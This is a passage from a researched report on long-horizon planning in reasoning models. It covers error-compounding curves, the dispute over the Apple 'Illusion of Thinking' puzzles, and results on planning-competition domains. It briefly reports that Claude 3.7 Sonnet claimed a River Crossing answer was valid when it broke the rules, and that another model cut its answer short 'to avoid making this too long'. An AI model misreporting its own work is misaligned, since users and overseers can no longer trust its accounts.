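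| 14 billion | 131 |
| 32 billion | 212 |
| 70 billion | 363 |

The largest model has about 47 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its decay scale is only about 14 times as long. On average, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the scale by 1.61. Larger models could handle longer lists, but each additional parameter contributed less. Sinha and colleagues had seen no sign of diminishing gains from model size, but they compared at most four sizes per family, with reasoning switched off.

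The results were less regular on the other tasks. At the recommended settings, the 14-billion-parameter model had a decay scale of 615 for finding an item in a list, compared with 287 for the 32-billion-parameter model. For brackets and for counting ones, the version of the curve that predicted the data better gave estimates too uncertain to rule out that size had no benefit. Size was also not the only difference between the five models, since the largest comes from the Llama family and the others from Qwen.

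Laber and colleagues chose an exponential curve in advance and compared only two versions of it, which differed in how they treated the floor. The exponential curve fits the addition results well, but they didn't test whether a curve of another shape would fit better.

### Where the formula breaks down

Although the seqBench curves look roughly exponential, the position of the first mistake doesn't fit a constant error rate. With a constant rate, a model would be just as likely to go wrong at step 5 in an 80-step maze as in a 20-step maze, but Ramezanali and colleagues found early errors considerably more common in the longer mazes. They suggest that a problem's overall complexity affects a model's reasoning from the start.

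Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this more directly. The model gets a starting digit and two lists of numbers, and at each step it multiplies the current value by the next number in one list and adds the next number from the other. Zhao made 48-step problems and a 24-step version of each that kept only the first half. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when they were part of a 96-step problem than when they were the whole task.

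In one version, Zhao supplied the full 48-step lists but asked for only the first 24 values. The longer lists alone accounted for most of the loss on Qwen3-8B and about half on gpt-oss-20b. Longer lists may make the right entry harder to find, or they may cause errors by leading the model to write more working. Zhao could not separate these possibilities.

Errors also became more frequent later in the run. If the error rate were constant, the chance of getting 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting 24 right. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 50 to 63 percentage points below that prediction across the experiments. When Zhao gave it the correct value at step 24 and presented the second half as a new problem, its error rate returned to about the level of a fresh 24-step task, so the late steps were not harder in themselves. A rising error rate makes accuracy fall faster than p^H,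 a pattern that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning.

A model can complete longer plans if it corrects its mistakes. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of those mistakes before they matter. Its effective error rate is then 0.1%, and the length of plan it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Its success curve would be identical to that of a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes and never fixes any. Voting between several attempts at a step could have a similar effect.

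Errors can also cluster in a few difficult places. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only a small share of tokens determine whether a long answer is right, and that the rest become almost certain as the text builds up. If 10 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are critical and carry a 2% risk of error each, while the others carry practically none, the answer would be correct about 82% of the time. A 2% risk on every token would leave almost no chance of success. This is a good objection to applying the formula token by token, but it is weaker for a puzzle in which a single illegal move spoils the whole plan, because every move is then critical.

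### What a falling curve does not reveal

The average of many tasks can decline quite differently from any single task. Take two equally common types of puzzle. On the easy type a model gets 99.9% of steps right, on the hard type it gets 95% right, and both rates are constant:

| Steps | Success on easy puzzles | Success on hard puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 98% | 28% | 63% |
| 50 | 95% | 8% | 51% |
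| 100 | 90% | 1% | 46% |
| 200 | 82% | less than 0.1% | 41% |

The average falls by 37 points over the first 25 steps but by only 5 points between step 100 and step 200. The decline slows because the model has already failed the hard puzzles, and nearly all the remaining successes are on easy ones. Someone who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the model becomes more reliable as it goes on.

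Ord mentioned this problem in a 2025 footnote, when he proposed that AI agents have a constant failure rate. He withdrew that hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Hamilton's curve has an extra parameter that is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it declines during a task. The estimates were mostly around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

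Zhao then showed mathematically that such a curve cannot establish that failure rates decline within a task, because constant or even rising rates could produce the same curve if some tasks are harder than others. Repeated attempts at the same task give more information, and in METR's data they suggest that failure rates rise within a task for several of the strongest models. But this inference depends on the opening of a long task being as easy as a short task, and Zhao's own experiment found a case where it was not.

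The choice of curve matters most when estimating how long a task a model can complete with high reliability. According to Ord, Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, but the task length Hamilton's predicts for 99% success is a twentieth of what METR's predicts. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time is therefore a poor guide to the length it can complete almost every time.

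Even a perfectly exponential decline need not come from a chain of separate mistakes. One of Laber and colleagues' four tasks was to find the item at a given position in a list, which a computer can do in a single operation. They described the decline on this task with the same exponential formula as for the addition task. A model may count along the list, in which case errors could compound, but the curve doesn't show whether it does.

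The steps researchers count also may not match the steps a model takes. In the addition task, the written working in correct answers grew more slowly than the list of numbers. The researchers suggest that a model might add several numbers at once without writing down each sum, so adding 100 numbers may take fewer than 100 steps.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different mechanism for errors on long, repetitive tasks. They argue that small inaccuracies build up in attention, the part of the network that draws information from earlier tokens, and that the model writes a wrong token once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with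 some exceptions. On this account, a model can fail a long task even though it has learned the procedure, and the failure need not come from a mistake at any single step.

Records of individual steps can distinguish causes of failure that overall accuracy can't. In seqBench, Llama 4 Maverick rarely invented rooms, but it left out more of the necessary actions as the solutions got longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes skipped the detour to collect a key. Missing the key is closer to a planning failure than to a slip in carrying out a known plan, but overall accuracy counts either one as a failed attempt.

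## Does the number of moves predict where models fail?

The number of moves predicts where models fail only within a single puzzle. Models get the Tower of Hanoi wrong more often as added disks increase the number of moves. But Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves, yet failed a River Crossing problem that takes 11.

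The paper became famous for its broader claim that reasoning models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" once a problem is complex enough. Critics replied the same month that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others required extremely long answers. The Apple team then dropped some tests, added others and published a revised version at the NeurIPS conference.

### The four puzzles and the test

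Shojaee and colleagues wanted problems whose difficulty they could adjust, which standard mathematics benchmarks don't allow. They used the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the length of the shortest plan, while plans in the other three puzzles grow much more slowly.

The puzzles also differ in how easily a player can get stuck. In Checkers Jumping, pieces can only move forward. With two red pieces, a gap and two blue pieces in a row, the solution takes eight moves, but a player can get stuck after two. If the inner red piece slides into the gap and the outer one follows, the gap ends up behind both of them, where no piece can reach it. The Tower of Hanoi has no such traps, because a player can undo any move.

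River Crossing has the most demanding rule. Each pair consists of an actor and an agent, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The rule applies on both banks and in the boat, so the solver has to check three groups on every trip. The boat held two people when there were two or three pairs, and three people when there were more.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models with and without reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model trained to imitate R1. For the NeurIPS version, they added a third pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B.

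Each model gave 25 answers at each puzzle size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A program played through each answer move by move. It accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal, even one longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made the answer wrong.

### Three ranges of difficulty

On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both kinds scored zero. This pattern held when both kinds had the same total number of tokens, which let models with shorter answers make more attempts.

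On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right answer early in its written working and then explored wrong ones. In one example with two disks, it found the three-move solution at once and then repeated it six times, partly because the goal description seemed to be missing a disk. With five to seven disks, the solutions in its working tended to improve as it went on. With eight or more, almost none were right at any point.

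The models wrote more working as the puzzles got harder. Surprisingly, near the size at which accuracy reached zero, they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales. In the corridors of Monti and colleagues, however, the working kept getting longer as accuracy fell, so the drop isn't a general feature of failure.

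### Right at 31 moves, wrong at 11

If models could plan only a fixed number of moves ahead, they should fail at similar plan lengths in all four puzzles. These are the lengths that Shojaee and colleagues give for the two models they examined most closely:

| Model and puzzle | Moves needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Hanoi with 5 disks | 31 | nearly always right |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Hanoi with 8 disks | 255 | nearly always wrong, typically from about move 40 or 50 |
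| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Hanoi with 10 disks | 1,023 | wrong, often from about move 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Hanoi with 12 disks | 4,095 | wrong, sometimes before move 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, River Crossing with 3 pairs | 11 | wrong, from about move 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Hanoi with 8 disks | 255 | right 18.2% of the time |
| DeepSeek-R1, Hanoi with 9 disks | 511 | almost never right |
| DeepSeek-R1, Checkers Jumping with 4 pieces a side | 24 | almost never right |
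| DeepSeek-R1, River Crossing with 3 pairs | 11 | almost never right |

R1 sometimes wrote 255 correct moves in a row in one puzzle but almost never managed 11 in another. The team describes the same contrast across Claude, R1 and o3-mini, which scored above 50% on Tower of Hanoi problems of about 100 moves but consistently failed River Crossing and Checkers Jumping problems with about a tenth as many.

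A larger search does not explain this. River Crossing offers more options per move, but three pairs and a boat have only 128 possible arrangements, including unsafe ones, compared with 6,561 for Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained few large River Crossing problems. That is plausible for large instances, but three pairs with a two-seat boat is the traditional form of the puzzle and probably appears many times in training data from the web.

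One of Claude's attempts suggests a more direct cause, which is that it checked the rule badly. With only two pairs, Claude rejected a legal position because it overlooked that both agents were on the same bank. Its final answer then left an actor on the far bank with the wrong agent, but Claude said this hadn't happened. Mistakes like these can ruin a plan of five trips as easily as one of 50. A single example can't show how often this happened, but it is consistent with errors that begin around move 4.

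### Why a steady decline can look like a collapse

The word "collapse" suggests a threshold. For the Tower of Hanoi, though, a constant error rate would produce almost the same picture. R1's 18.2% success over 255 moves is what a model would achieve if it got each move right 99.3% of the time and never recovered from a mistake. Because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, it squares the success rate:

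| Disks | Moves | Success with 99.3% step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Plotted against the number of disks, accuracy falls from 66% to 3% in three steps. In 25 attempts at nine disks, the model would have about a 43% chance of getting none right, so a score of zero there is not evidence of a new kind of failure.

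Shojaee and colleagues have evidence against a constant error rate. Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks, even though it got through more than 100 moves with ten. Longer problems also sometimes led to earlier errors in the mazes of Ramezanali and colleagues.

The team also tested whether random token sampling caused the failures. They set R1's temperature to zero, so that it always wrote the token it rated most likely, and it failed at the same puzzle sizes or smaller ones. On Blocks World puzzles with four blocks, it collapsed at temperature zero but solved 44.1% with normal sampling. This shows that unlucky sampling was not the main problem. Slips could still have accumulated, because a model can rate a wrong move as most likely.

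The calculation does not predict the River Crossing results. A model with 99.3% step accuracy would get 11 moves right about 93% of the time, but R1 almost never did. R1 must have made far more errors per move on this puzzle.

### Did the models run out of room?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, argued that the Apple team had mistaken flaws in the test for failures of reasoning. Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, and later described the reply as a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder. A post quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) calls it "obvious satire". Several of its objections were still sound, and other researchers took them up.

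One objection was that the Tower of Hanoi requires very long answers. Lawsen first overstated the length by assuming that models rewrote the full list of moves at every step. In the revised version, Lawsen assumes a single list at about 10 tokens per move. Twelve disks then take about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but thirteen exceed it at about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all results for more than twelve disks.

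Lawsen accepts that the token limit can't directly explain the failures at eight disks, where the answer takes only about 2,550 tokens. The comment suggests instead that the models chose to stop early, and cites a replication on Twitter in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Some answers probably did end with a shortened list of moves. But shortening a list doesn't explain illegal moves, because the moves that remain should still be correct. Shojaee and colleagues found that the answers typically went wrong at around move 40 of 255.

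Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This is good evidence that the models had learned the algorithm but weak evidence that they could carry it out, since the program is a standard textbook exercise and a computer would generate the moves. The Apple team had ruled out tools because the code was probably in the training data.

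*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output explanation more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. It also wrote less per request on puzzles it could not solve, so having to write a huge answer can't be the only reason for the fall in effort.

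The experiment by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues rules out the explanation that the models failed only because they had to write everything at once. It doesn't quite support their conclusion that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle. Eight disks still need 255 correct moves and one mistake still ends the run, so a model that gets each move right 99.3% of the time would fail about four times in five, whether the moves are made in one request or many.

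In a second version, two copies of Gemini took turns and could see each other's moves. They began to struggle at four disks, a 15-move puzzle. Most of their moves were legal, but they went back and forth without getting closer to the goal, and their token use stayed high. This looks more like poor planning than careless execution, and the same model could handle puzzles of this length when it worked alone.

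### Crossings that nobody can make

Lawsen's strongest objection is that the original paper included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution and scored every answer to them as a failure. With a three-seat boat, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs. Lawsen also says that models got zero for recognising this, but gives no example of a model doing so.

Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from the revised paper. They point out that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips. They are right, and this finding, which matters most for the comparison with the Tower of Hanoi, still stands. The removed results added little to it, because a model that can't get three pairs across will also fail with five.

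The team could have kept the larger puzzles by using a four-seat boat, but they argue that this changes the problem too much to make it a good test of planning. With four seats, one pair can take the others across one pair at a time, returning together for the next. Partners are never separated, so nobody can break the rule. With N pairs this takes 2N − 3 trips, or 197 for 100 pairs, and the solver never has to make a real choice.

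With three seats the method breaks down, because the ferrymen leave room for only one passenger. Pairs have to separate, and the order in which they do so matters. Five pairs can still cross in 11 trips:

1. Three actors cross and one comes back.
2. That actor takes a fourth across and comes back again, which leaves three actors on the far bank.
3. The agents of those three join them.
4. One complete pair returns, so that three pairs are on the near bank and two on the far bank.
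5. The three agents on the near bank cross.
6. One actor comes back to fetch two of the three who are waiting.
7. The last actor's agent returns, and the two of them cross together.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable instances, with ten attempts at each. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which they describe as taking up to 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a three-seat boat, where it had great trouble even though the solution takes only 11 moves. It spent more tokens on that setting and on four pairs than on any other.

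The number of moves doesn't distinguish easy problems from hard ones, even at 11 moves. Getting three pairs across in a two-seat boat also takes 11 trips, and the researchers report that Gemini had little difficulty with two-seat problems.

They explain the peak at five pairs as a boundary between two regions, one with few but obvious solutions and one with many. Their description of the second region can't be right, because it refers to puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-seat boat, and by their own criterion those puzzles have no solution. The ferry method is a simpler explanation. Gemini did well where a short rule generates the whole plan, and badly where it had to work out whom to keep apart.

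These results show that a reasoning model can solve River Crossing, but they do not contradict the failures the Apple team found at three pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a different and stronger model, and did not rerun Claude or R1.

### Did the prompt ask for the shortest plan?

Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves, while the checker accepted any valid one. A model that followed the instruction would have been looking for an optimal plan. Finding one is NP-hard in Blocks World (no known method solves every large case quickly), while near-optimal plans are comparatively easy to find.

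The prompt printed in the revised paper no longer includes the word "minimum". Shojaee and colleagues don't discuss this objection in their replies, so it is unclear how much the wording affected their scores. With normal sampling, R1's accuracy reached zero only at 30 blocks.

### Following a supplied algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues also tried putting a solution algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy did not improve, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The researchers had expected the algorithm to help, since following a procedure should take less work than finding one.

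For the Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm was the standard recursive one. Critics suggested that the models already knew it. If so, giving it to them again would make no difference, and their failures would be errors in carrying out the steps, like those that Sinha and colleagues measured.

In response, the Apple team repeated the test on Checkers Jumping, whose solution is less familiar, and again found no benefit from supplying the algorithm. They take this as proof of a general weakness in execution. But the algorithm they supplied is a generic search that tries each possible slide or jump and backtracks when it gets stuck. A model that follows it still has to explore dead ends, so the test doesn't remove the need to find a plan. *LEAD* (2026) uses a cleaner set-up, with the optimal strategy for both puzzles in the prompt.

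### Later models on the same puzzles

The scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 are now out of date. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5-mini, working without a planner, solved 73% of their Tower of Hanoi problems across a range of sizes, even though they asked for the shortest plan. They present this as a rebuttal of the Apple paper, but an average over several sizes doesn't show where the failures began.

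They also reran the longest corridors from *SokoBench*, which have 90 to 100 squares. In the original data, GPT-5-mini solved about 13% of them. In the rerun, without a planner, GPT-5 solved 34%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 78% and Gemini 3 Flash 76%. These percentages are uncertain because the researchers used GPT-5-mini to judge whether plans were correct, and GPT-5-mini is bad at counting long corridors. If the percentages are even roughly right, some models have no barrier at 25 or 30 moves in that puzzle either.

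The broadest later comparison comes from Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models on nine puzzles, among them three of the Apple team's four, at five or six levels of difficulty. They do not state which puzzle sizes the levels stand for, so their results give an order of models but no plan lengths:

| Puzzle | Models that lasted longest |
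|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, the only ones still succeeding at level 4 |
| Checkers Jumping | GPT-5 Pro, though every model had failed by levels 5 to 6 |
| River Crossing | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, which remained stable throughout |

DeepSeek V3.2 got further than GPT-5 Pro before failing in the Tower of Hanoi, but GPT-5 Pro got further in the other two puzzles. If each model had a single limit on how many moves it could plan, the model with the higher limit should have gotten further in all three.

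Utsho and colleagues interpret the sharp drops between levels as a sign that models rely on brittle shortcuts, since genuine reasoning should decline gradually. But they also note that compounding errors cause a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, so even a solver that understood the puzzle perfectly would decline sharply if it made occasional mistakes. Their "collapse" category also includes answers left unfinished when the token budget ran out, and they did not raise the budget for harder levels.

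Mannem and colleagues trained small models directly on the puzzles. In their set, Blocks World took about eight moves on average and River Crossing about seven, so the two can be compared with plan length nearly constant. Their best model solved 97% of the Blocks World puzzles held back for validation and 81% of those outside the training range, but no model solved any River Crossing puzzles. These were small, older networks without long reasoning, so their scores don't carry over to models such as GPT-5 Pro, but a difference of one move can't explain the gap between the two puzzles.

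### What the number of moves measures

Two of the Apple team's findings still hold after the dispute. The reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi long before they ran out of space, and most of them failed a River Crossing problem of 11 moves. The scores of zero on River Crossing problems with six or more pairs do not hold, nor does the broad reading of the paper as evidence that such models can't reason past a certain complexity. The forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* notes that larger models had already reduced many of the limitations that earlier critics reported.

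Each move is a chance to make a mistake, so the number of moves predicts failure fairly well when every move carries a similar risk. This is roughly true within one puzzle that follows a fixed recipe, but the risk per move varies too much between puzzles for the number of moves to predict failure across them. Claude's first error came at around move 100 in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi and around move 4 in River Crossing. A limit of 25 moves measured in a corridor therefore can't be applied to another puzzle unless we know how often the model goes wrong at each step there.

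## How long a plan can the strongest models get right?

GPT-5 has written a valid plan of 1,729 steps, and three models from the second half of 2026 solved every sliding puzzle in a test where the shortest possible solutions took as many as 60 moves. So there is no general limit of about 25 moves on the plans that reasoning models can produce. But models of the same generation still fail on other puzzles that need much shorter plans, and the longest valid plans come from problems that can be solved mostly by following a simple recipe.

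### What PlanBench led researchers to expect

For several years, most of the evidence on whether language models can plan came from PlanBench, a set of formal planning problems that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023. According to the history in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, 2026), that work showed that models' plans often look plausible but fail when a program checks them. Many more plans failed when the researchers disguised the names of actions and objects. The new names don't change the problem, so a solver that works only from the stated rules should do just as well.

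In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1, a model without built-in reasoning, solved 92% of ordinary Blocks World puzzles but only 18% of the disguised ones. In 2024, a group of planning researchers argued in the title of a position paper that language models "can't plan" but can help a system that has a reliable checker.

Newer reasoning models have made much of this evidence out of date. La Malfa and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash, working without a planner, solved about 97% of the problems in four PlanBench collections, two of them with disguised names. They also found that GPT-5.4 did much worse unless they added their own planning system. Still, PlanBench is now too easy for the best models, so finding their limits requires larger problems.

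### 360 new competition problems

Corrêa and colleagues published *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* in November 2025, then revised and retitled it in May 2026, adding newer models. They took eight domains (types of problem) from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, and generated 45 new tasks in each. The new tasks cover about the same range of sizes as the competition's, but are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

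Each model received the PDDL files for a task, a list of common pitfalls, and two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt and no tools. A validator called VAL checked every step, and any valid plan counted as correct, regardless of length.

The table shows how large the tasks were and how many of them GPT-5 and the classical planner LAMA each solved. LAMA had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core.

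| Domain | What the solver does | Largest task | LAMA's longest plan | Solved by LAMA | Solved by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | rearranges towers of blocks | 477 blocks | 1,194 | 28 | 21 |
| Childsnack | makes and serves sandwiches | 284 children | 252 | 18 | 38 |
| Floortile | paints a pattern with robots | 899 tiles | 62 | 10 | 10 |
| Miconic | runs a lift | 470 passengers | 1,438 | 45 | 35 |
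| Rovers | collects samples and images | 29 rovers | 1,194 | 34 | 14 |
| Sokoban | pushes boxes onto goals | 78 boxes | 860 | 21 | 15 |
| Spanner | collects spanners, tightens nuts | 474 spanners | 21 | 15 | 45 |
| Transport | delivers packages | 49 vehicles | 212 | 33 | 27 |

GPT-5 solved 205 of the 360 tasks, and the classical planner LAMA solved 204. DeepSeek R1 solved 157 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 155. In the revised version, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best classical planner solved 234.

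GPT-5 and LAMA nearly tied overall, but their results differed widely by domain. GPT-5 solved 50 more tasks than LAMA in Childsnack and Spanner combined, and 49 fewer across the other six domains. As noted earlier, a simple rule avoids trouble in both Childsnack and Spanner.

These domains are also hard for LAMA for reasons that have little to do with plan length. In Childsnack, a planner that has to list every legal first move may run out of time or memory. In Spanner, LAMA chooses moves using estimates that ignore what a move destroys, so they don't reflect that walking past a spanner means losing it. This explains the odd figure of 21 in the table. LAMA solved only the smaller Spanner tasks, while GPT-5 solved all of them.

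"Rival" is thus a fair description of the totals, but the two kinds of system fail differently. LAMA never returns an invalid plan, and when it fails, it has usually run out of time or memory. A language model may fail by returning an invalid plan that looks valid. Language models also need far more computing power. DeepSeek R1 takes an estimated 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run, while LAMA had 8 GiB of memory.

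### When the names mean nothing

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the files with a random string. The names for rovers, waypoints and driving between waypoints became meaningless, so a model could rely only on the formal rules.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
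| LAMA | 204 | 204 |

The disguise doesn't change the number of moves, the choices at each state or the dead ends, so a limit on plan length cannot explain why GPT-5 solved 53 fewer tasks. The researchers conclude that the models still rely on the meaning of names, though less than earlier ones did. The disguise affected R1 most, reducing the number of tasks it solved from 19 to 3 in Blocksworld and from 10 to none in Sokoban.

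Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with random strings in some domains. Its score rose from 21 to 28 in Blocksworld and from 30 to 39 in Spanner, although it fell from 23 to 9 in Miconic. Some of this is probably chance, since the model had only one attempt per task. But Gemini also wrote much more reasoning on the disguised tasks, so it may have failed some of the ordinary ones by reasoning too little. If so, its scores on the ordinary tasks understate its ability.

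### What 1,729 steps require

The models produced several valid plans of more than 500 steps. The longest was GPT-5's 1,729-step plan in Miconic, where a lift picks up passengers and takes them to their floors.

This plan is impressive evidence of accurate execution. A model that got 99% of steps right and never corrected a mistake would have about one chance in 35 million of completing 1,729 steps. At 99.9%, it would succeed about 18% of the time. GPT-5 must have been at least roughly that accurate on this task, or have caught its errors before answering. The result agrees with Sinha and colleagues' test, in which GPT-5 kept a running total for more than 2,000 steps.

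The 1,729-step Miconic plan is much weaker evidence of looking ahead. In the usual version of Miconic, the lift can travel between any two floors in one action. A solver can serve passengers one at a time by going to the passenger's floor, letting them in, going to their destination and letting them out. This takes at most four actions per passenger, or 1,880 for the 470 passengers in the largest task. The passengers' trips don't interfere with each other, and no action can make the task unsolvable. A 1,729-step plan can therefore consist of more than 400 four-step trips, and the solver doesn't need to think about the next trip until it has finished the current one.

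GPT-5's plan was not the shortest possible. LAMA solved all 45 Miconic tasks in at most 1,438 steps each, so its plan for this task was at least 291 steps shorter. Even the shortest plan must be long, though, because every passenger has to board once and get out once, which takes at least 800 actions for 400 passengers. GPT-5 therefore solved a problem that requires many hundreds of moves, although a solver can break it into very small pieces.

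GPT-5 also failed 10 of the 45 Miconic tasks, even though a recipe this simple would solve them all. Even if a model has learned a recipe, it may not use it, or it may make a mistake while applying it to hundreds of passengers.

### Taking every tower apart

In Blocksworld, the researchers could see from the plans that Gemini 3.1 Pro often followed a set method, unstacking everything before building the goal towers. This method cannot get stuck, because the next block needed is always free.

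It can be very wasteful, though. Take a tower of 50 blocks in which only the top two have to swap places. The shortest plan takes four moves:

1. Move the top block to the table.
2. Move the second block to the table.
3. Put the former top block back on the tower.
4. Put the other block on top of it.

Unstacking the whole tower takes 49 moves and rebuilding it takes another 49, for a total of 98. Both this plan and the four-move plan count as correct, so a 98-move plan on a chart of valid plans may come from a problem that required only four.

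The lengths of valid plans therefore don't show how far ahead the models can plan in these eight domains. Measuring that would require the shortest plan for each task, and even LAMA's plans may be longer than necessary.

The strategy is still sensible, because the researchers asked for any valid plan and a method that avoids search is a good way to find one. A person with 477 blocks to sort would probably do the same. The result shows that a model can recognise that a problem has an easy general solution and carry it out at length. This ability matters in practice, but it is different from anticipating the consequences of a hard choice.

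Unsolvable problems would make a useful check, because no recipe leads to the goal and a solver has to notice this. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocks World problems. In their own experiments, models recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts, but the models tested included small, old ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the result may be a poor guide to current models.

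### Rovers and Sokoban

Recipes help less in Rovers and Sokoban, where the planners stay well ahead. In the revised study, the language models solved at most 16 of 45 tasks in Rovers, against 34 for the best planner, and 15 in Sokoban, against 22. GPT-5 had already solved 14 in Rovers and 15 in Sokoban. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40 more tasks than GPT-5 overall, so nearly all of the improvement came in other domains.

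The two domains are probably hard for different reasons. A rover can use only certain routes, has to calibrate its camera before each picture, and can transmit data only from places in view of the lander. With up to 29 rovers, a solver has to track a lot of information, and one forgotten condition invalidates the plan. In Sokoban the rules are simple, but a single push can make the level unsolvable many moves before the problem becomes apparent. Corrêa and colleagues didn't sort the failures by cause, so this explanation is based on the domains' rules, not the models' mistakes.

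Floortile shows even more clearly that a task can be hard without needing a long plan. LAMA and GPT-5 each solved only 10 of the 45 tasks, although the longest plan LAMA found there has just 62 steps. Robots can't walk over tiles they have painted, so they can trap themselves. The 62-step maximum covers only the tasks LAMA solved, and the larger ones would need longer plans. But LAMA can write a 1,438-step plan for a lift and struggles with a few dozen steps in Floortile, so it is clearly not limited by the number of steps, and the same seems to be true of GPT-5.

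### Easy steps that depend on each other

*LongCoT*, a benchmark presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, shows much weaker results on long reasoning. It contains 2,500 expert-designed problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short question and an answer that a program or person can check, but solving it requires working through a network of steps that build on each other, which takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The leading models can do each step on its own, but when the benchmark was released, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%.

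The low scores are consistent with the long plans that Corrêa and colleagues reported. In Miconic, one passenger's trip doesn't affect how to serve the next, while in LongCoT a step may need the results of several earlier ones. A model can't solve the parts of such a problem separately, so it has to work out what to do first, keep intermediate results and recall them when needed.

The benchmark's designers attribute the failures to reasoning over a long horizon, because the models can do each step on its own. That is reasonable, but a model can still make occasional mistakes on steps it can do. If a problem took 100 steps and one mistake ruined the answer, a model with 97.7% step accuracy would score about 10%. With 1,000 steps, 99.77% step accuracy would give the same score. A score below 10% could therefore reflect small slips, poor management of the whole problem, or both.

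*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) found a similar decline on yes-or-no questions of pure logic. GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to a reasoning depth of 16 and got worse at 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate up to a depth of 12, but was close to guessing at 22. These depths count layers of deduction, so they aren't directly comparable with the 25-move limit from the corridors. They also depend on the kind of problem, since most of the models in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* followed simple chains of 64 implications almost perfectly.

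GPT-5.2's score of 9.8% on LongCoT may be far below what current models can do, because AI has improved quickly since the first half of 2026, when LongCoT was new. As of December 2026, there seem to be no published LongCoT scores for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

### Sliding puzzles in October 2026

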